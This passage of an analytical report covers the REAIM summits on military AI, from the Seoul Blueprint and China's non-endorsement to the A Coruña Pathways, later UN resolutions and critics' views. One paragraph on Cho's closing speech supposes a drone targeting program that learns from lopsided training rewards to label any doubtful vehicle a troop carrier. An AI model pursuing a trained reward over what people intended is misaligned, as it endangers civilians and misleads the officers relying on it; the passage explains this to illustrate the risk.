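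Point 9 also calls for "appropriate" human involvement, including measures related to human judgement and control over the use of force. Governments did not define "appropriate", so one air force could require an officer to study every image, another could let an officer approve targets in batches, and both could say they were following the Blueprint. In point 11, governments encourage legal reviews of whether armed forces can use a new system lawfully. In point 12, they stress that none of this should hamper research and development.

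The third area, points 13 to 20, covers future governance. Point 14 recognises that countries are at different stages of adopting AI and have different security concerns. In points 15 and 16, governments promise to cooperate on building expertise, especially for developing countries, which addresses part of Park's concern about latecomers. Point 17 calls for more discussion of how armed forces and others should collect, store, share and delete the data their systems rely on.

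Unlike the Call to Action, the Blueprint refers by name to both weapons and humanitarian law.

### China's refusal

By the official count, 61 states endorsed the text, including the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Japan, Pakistan and Ukraine. About 30 states sent a government representative but did not endorse it. China was the most important of these, and had supported the Call to Action a year earlier.

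China withheld its support mainly because of the wording on human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) also linked the refusal to the nuclear clause. China did not confirm this. The day after the summit, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China had sent a delegation and explained its principles, such as a "people-centered approach" and support for multilateralism, but she gave no reason for withholding support (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024*).

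The clause covers more than the final decision to launch. Governments called it "especially crucial" to keep human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. "Informing" would include missile-warning software, and "executing" would include passing on a launch order. A government could be sure that only its leader may order a launch and still not want to make promises about its warning systems.

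The United States had put the same clause in the first version of its Political Declaration, in February 2023, and dropped it from the November version. China had not joined that declaration and may not have wanted to accept part of it through the Blueprint.

Two months after the Seoul summit, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their bilateral statement was narrower than the Seoul clause and did not mention informing or executing that decision. This suggests that China objected less to the principle than to the broader wording or the forum, though this is a guess. The nuclear clause is unlikely to explain all the other refusals, since most of the states that stayed out have no nuclear weapons.

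"We will never have the whole world on board", Brekelmans told Reuters. He said that what to do about countries that do not comply was a "complicated dilemma".

### Cho's speeches and Park's

Cho kept much of Park's framing. He described South Korea as a global pivotal state, thanked the Netherlands for starting the summits, and called the mix of governments, companies and experts the "unique strength" of REAIM (Cho (2024), in *Opening Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul*). His call for new norms "before our time is up" resembled Park's call to act "before it is too late". Instead of Park's *Terminator* reference, Cho used Talos, the bronze guardian of Greek myth, and Stephen Hawking's warning that creating AI might be the last big event in human history.

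Cho was more specific about law than Park. He cited the Geneva Conventions of 1949, the core treaties on protecting people in war, as a precedent, rather than the conferences hosted by South Korea that Park had cited. He pointed out that governments agreed on these treaties only after the world wars had killed countless people. He also asked for legal reviews and for ways to stop autonomous weapons making life-and-death decisions "without appropriate human oversight", neither of which Park had mentioned.

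Unlike Park, Cho did not mention North Korea in his opening or closing speech, nor did he repeat Park's arguments about invisible software and latecomers. He may have thought that a host speaking to more than 90 delegations should not dwell on his own country's enemy.

Not all of the differences came from Cho himself. He organised his opening speech around "three A's" (assessment, application and anchoring governance), which were the panel topics the ministry had published on 1 August. The two men also spoke in different circumstances, Park at the end of a first meeting and Cho with a negotiated text to present.

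In his closing speech, Cho listed the risks of AI as unintended escalation, failures caused by bias, and "potentially devastating misalignment with human intent" (Cho (2024), in *Closing Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul*). A misaligned system pursues something other than what people wanted from it. If engineers reward the drone program in training for every military vehicle it finds but barely penalise false alarms, it may learn to mark any doubtful vehicle as a troop carrier. This differs from bias because the pictures are sound and the program does exactly what its training rewarded. Skynet is an extreme version of the same problem, so Cho's phrase expresses Park's "unintended consequences" more precisely.

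Cho was also more specific about benefits than Park, who had spoken only of "opportunities". He said that AI could make operations more precise, reduce harm to civilians and make peacekeeping more efficient. But greater precision does not guarantee less harm. If an air force films 10,000 buses a month and a better program cuts the share it wrongly marks from 3 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, the number of wrongly marked buses falls from about 30 a month to 10. But if the air force then films 50,000 buses a month because the program works so well, the number rises to about 50.

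## What have the summits changed, and what do their critics say?

Support for the summit documents rose slightly in Seoul and then fell sharply at the third summit, which Spain hosted in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026.

| Summit | States attending | Document | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | About 50 | Call to Action | 57 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 90 | Blueprint for Action | 61 | Yes | No |
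| A Coruña, 2026 | 85 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the close, later 45 | No | No |

*Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of GC REAIM, an expert commission that the Dutch foreign ministry set up, lists 58 signatory governments for the first summit and 63 for the second. These counts may include a few governments that signed late.

### Why fewer governments signed in A Coruña

Only 35 of the 85 governments present had endorsed the Pathways when the summit closed, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report. Three weeks later, RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) counted 40. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45 names.

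The ten late signers may have been waiting for approval rather than changing their minds. Before the summit, South Korea, Spain and the Netherlands held another five regional consultations, where officials explained that an endorsement may need clearance from several ministries. Afina reports in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* that a few of them had first seen the Seoul text at the Seoul summit. The closing-day figure therefore understated support, but the later total of 45 is still well below Seoul's.

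Several delegates said tension between the United States and Europe had made some governments wary of signing joint agreements. RSIS mentions the dispute over Greenland in particular, and says the summit lost some momentum when it was delayed from late 2025. Afina, who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even voluntary ones.

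American policy had also changed. Under Biden, the United States had been active in both earlier summits, but its work on the Political Declaration stopped when Donald Trump returned to office in 2025. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 permits "any lawful use" of military AI and mentions responsible AI only once, in a subtitle, according to Just Security. Allies could no longer expect to please the US government by signing, as they once had.

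China did not endorse the Pathways either, although they do not mention nuclear weapons. The Blueprint's nuclear clause was therefore probably not China's only objection, or else China had found new ones since. Several Latin American governments had disliked the clause for a different reason: they feared it would make nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Removing it won few of them over, and in Latin America only Chile, Ecuador and Panama endorsed the Pathways.

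Of the 45 endorsers, 28 are European and four are African. The United Kingdom, France and Pakistan are the only ones with nuclear weapons.

### What the Pathways added

The published Pathways have 28 paragraphs and are more practical than the earlier documents. Paragraph 15 recommends approving a system only for the uses in which it has been tested. For example, an air force that had tested its drone software only on images taken in summer would have to test it again before using it in winter. Other paragraphs cover records that investigators can follow, incident reporting, and a named official in each government to coordinate the work. Governments could also arrange crisis communications, so that one country can quickly ask another whether a drone's behaviour was a malfunction or an attack.

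Under paragraph 12, decision-support software should support human judgement, not replace it, and the right amount of human involvement depends on the task, the risks, training and fatigue. This is more helpful than the Blueprint's "appropriate", but it still sets no minimum, so people could disagree about whether a commander who approves 200 targets in a shift is following the guidance.

Governments could also draw on the work of the Global Commission on REAIM, chaired by Yun Byung-se, a former South Korean foreign minister. Its 17 other commissioners included the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The commission argued for "responsibility by design", which means building legal and ethical requirements into a system from the start instead of checking for them at the end. According to RSIS, the Pathways include two of the commission's five core recommendations.

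| The Commission's recommendation | In the Pathways? |
|---|---|
| Base military AI on ethical principles and international law | Yes |
| Agree, at a legally binding level, to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control | No |
| Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility, with training and rigorous testing | Yes |
| Set up a permanent dialogue among governments, companies and civil society | No |
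| Create a central expert network to share knowledge | No |

The count slightly understates how far governments accepted the last item, because paragraph 24 encourages regional centres of excellence and knowledge-sharing hubs, a looser version of the same idea. Governments mostly accepted the recommendations they could carry out at home and left out those that needed a new institution or a treaty. New institutions need money and staff, and RSIS did not find their absence surprising.

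The nuclear recommendation was the most ambitious. The commissioners asked for agreement "at a legally binding level" but weakened the request by letting governments meet it through national policy declarations, which do not usually bind anyone else.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for a non-binding resolution demanding human control over the command and communication systems of nuclear weapons. The United States, the United Kingdom and France voted against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). All three had endorsed the same principle in Seoul the year before, in the Blueprint's nuclear clause. They may have objected to other parts of the resolution, such as its reference to eliminating nuclear weapons.

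### The UN resolutions

The clearest result of the summits is at the UN. Soon after the Seoul summit, the Netherlands and South Korea proposed a General Assembly resolution on AI in the military domain. The First Committee, where all member states discuss disarmament, approved it by 165 votes to 2, with only Russia and North Korea against (United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*). The full Assembly then adopted it as resolution 79/239, asking Secretary-General António Guterres to collect the views of governments and others and write a report. In it, he recommended a dedicated process on the subject, open to all states.

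The two countries proposed a second resolution in 2025. This time the United States voted no. Its delegation argued that the text could lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over a critical technology (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The text's main effect, however, was to arrange a three-day meeting. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 as resolution 80/58, by 167 votes to 5. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States opposed it, and China voted in favour.

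Governments held the meeting in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Most wanted a new UN process, and many favoured an open-ended working group, a committee that any member state can join. China supported a new process, and Russia said it could accept one that worked by consensus and included all the big powers. The United States did not attend (Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*).

On 30 October 2026, the First Committee approved the third resolution, which provides for a "structured dialogue". According to Nguyen's *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026), it received 171 votes, five more than the second had received at the same stage. The total alone does not show how the United States and Russia voted, but neither had shown much sign of changing its position. The full Assembly has probably adopted the text as well, since it seldom rejects what the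 committee has approved and was already passing other resolutions on international security by 4 December, when CGTN's *중국 제출 결의안, 유엔총회서 또다시 압도적 찬성 통과* (2026) reported the adoption of a Chinese one.

The dialogues will take place in Geneva in 2027 and 2028. They seem to fall short of the working group that many governments had wanted in June. Timing may explain this. The committee voted three weeks before a conference that was to decide the future of the separate talks on autonomous weapons, and many governments wanted to know the outcome before committing to another process.

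South Korea continued this work after Yoon lost office in April 2025, so the policy no longer depends on his slogans, whatever they contributed at the start. The second and third resolutions both came to a vote under President Lee Jae-myung, who is from the rival party. Seoul also endorsed the Pathways and helped pay for the study of the 2025 consultations.

### Has any country changed its military policy?

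At the 2025 consultations, officials from some governments reported using the Call to Action and the Blueprint to write national strategies and guidelines for their armed forces. Some said REAIM had informed their reviews of whether new weapons would be lawful, which states conduct under Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Many African strategies date from 2024 and 2025, and participants said the 2024 consultations had prompted officials to start work on them.

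This is the best evidence available, but it is fairly weak. Afina does not name the governments that reported these effects, so nobody can compare their policies before and after. The officials were also speaking at meetings convened by the REAIM organisers, and may have given generous answers out of politeness. And many countries would have written AI strategies in those years anyway, after the arrival of ChatGPT and the outbreak of war in Ukraine and Gaza.

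National policies may also have influenced which governments endorsed the summit documents. Several governments said they could endorse a document because they already had a national policy that matched it, while others held back because they had none. Part of the overlap between REAIM's principles and its members' policies may therefore have existed before they signed.

No case has come to light of an armed force, such as an air force, citing a summit document as its reason for changing its rules for approving targets or refusing to buy a system. Such a case would be convincing evidence of the summits' influence. The nearest thing to a documented change by a major military power is the American one, and it went in the opposite direction. But armed forces rarely publish such rules, and the first document with much practical detail is only ten months old.

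### The case for a treaty

Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign, wants new law to ensure human control over the use of force. The summits have achieved very little by that standard, since no government has taken on a legal duty at any of them. Some governments also worry that countries will apply voluntary principles unevenly and as they please.

The talks on autonomous weapons are a useful comparison because they cover a narrower subject and could produce a treaty. In 2025 the General Assembly voted 164 to 6 to call on the expert group, which dates from 2016, to finish the elements of an agreement, with a view to negotiations. The 2026 resolution had the support of 163 states (Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). But when members of the weapons convention met in November 2026, they agreed only to keep talking. Opposition from the United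 States, Russia and other large arms producers had weakened the text, which left open whether any future measures would be binding (CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)).

The convention works by consensus, so a few governments can block more than 160. REAIM's lack of binding rules is therefore due less to its format than to the states that would have to accept them. The General Assembly decides by majority and could start treaty negotiations without the objectors, as campaigners can point out, but the treaty would bind only the countries that joined it, which worried Dutch ministers in 2023.

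Voluntary documents also carry more weight than this criticism suggests. Fifty governments went to A Coruña but did not endorse the Pathways, which they would have done if endorsement had no consequences. Some of them evidently expected that someone would later hold them to the text.

That also makes it harder to fix another problem, which is that the Blueprint was, as Just Security put it, "light" on how to carry out its principles. The organisers of the third summit agreed and supplied more detail, but support fell. American policy and the other disputes explain some of the drop, but a summit will probably still have to choose between precise commitments and a long list of signatures.

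### Duplication and the question of who is invited

Many governments doubt that a forum outside the UN should keep hosting discussions between states. A small foreign ministry may have one official for all of disarmament, who now has to follow REAIM, the autonomous weapons talks and the General Assembly. In October 2026 the UN's disarmament research institute announced another forum on military AI, as part of a centre it had opened that summer.

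RSIS considers the charge of rivalry misleading because the same two countries started the summits and sponsor the UN resolutions, and use the UN to bring REAIM's ideas to more states. The summits also give companies and researchers a much larger place than UN negotiations usually do. This is a good defence of the summits as meetings but a weaker one of their documents, because the UN texts now have almost four times as many supporters as the Pathways.

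Russia's delegation in Geneva was harsher, calling REAIM "destructive" and accusing a narrow group of countries of imposing ready-made solutions on everyone else. The organisers had excluded Russia because it invaded Ukraine, so its complaint about exclusion deserves limited sympathy. Its alternative was also less open than it sounded, because it proposed moving the subject to the UN Disarmament Commission, where any single state can block a decision and American opposition had already prevented formal meetings that year.

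However, friendlier governments share parts of the complaint. Some at the 2025 consultations saw REAIM as Western-led and worried about double standards. Others did not know how the hosts chose whom to invite, or had trouble with visas and with documents in English. The organisers can point to ten regional consultations in two years and to co-hosts such as Kenya and Pakistan. According to a United Nations transcript, they also described open consultations on the text when they introduced the 2025 resolution. It is unfair to call a group that can gather 171 votes "narrow", though the word is closer to the truth for the Pathways, whose listed supporters are largely European.

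### The missing great powers

Neither the United States nor China, the leading developers of AI, endorsed the latest document. In *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, Pearson asks whether such agreements can have any effect in practice while the most powerful countries ignore them. Armed forces are already using AI, and Pearson cites Ukraine, Gaza and the American-Israeli strike that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in February 2026. The strike reportedly relied on real-time analysis of his location.

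In A Coruña, Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described the difficulty as a "prisoner's dilemma". Suppose two rival countries can each put a new targeting program into service now or spend another year testing it. Both would be safer if both waited. But each fears falling behind if it waits alone, and each gains an advantage if only the other waits, so neither waits.

The dilemma applies to some precautions more than others. An air force that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier wastes a weapon and misses its target, so it benefits from reliable software whether or not its rival tests properly. The same goes for training officers and keeping records of mistakes. Much of the Pathways consists of such measures, and middle powers can adopt them without waiting for the United States or China. Measures that slow an armed force down, such as a limit on how many targets one officer may approve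 in an hour, do need the great powers, and REAIM has made little progress on them.

The great powers are still partly involved. China votes for the UN resolutions, and the research institute's new centre has received funding from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, according to its director in ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). Funding research is much easier than accepting a rule, but it maintains some contact.

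### Company influence

REAIM gives companies an unusually large role. They spoke and showed their products in Seoul, and the Pathways call on future hosts to strengthen links with industry. *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026), an essay from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that firms could gain undue influence over the rules meant to govern them. Governments insist that they alone make the decisions, but the essay argues that formal control is not enough if officials depend on companies to understand the subject.

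Suppose officials ask the maker of the drone program how to test it, and the company suggests 1,000 clear daytime pictures, on which its product does well. An official who understands image recognition will ask for pictures with dust, snow and half-hidden vehicles, but one who doesn't will accept the test, and the government will base its decision on a test the company chose.

Leaving companies out would not solve this, because they know how the systems work and make many of the choices that determine whether the systems are reliable. Governments that expect to buy military AI from abroad are among the keenest to have companies present. At the consultations, these governments wanted to know what data a supplier had used for training and who would pay if the product failed after the sale.

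Kenya will host the fourth summit in Nairobi in April 2027. It announced this during the Geneva meeting in June, after months of doubt about whether there would be a fourth summit. Just Security suggests that the summit could contribute most by giving countries in the global south better access to the people developing the technology.
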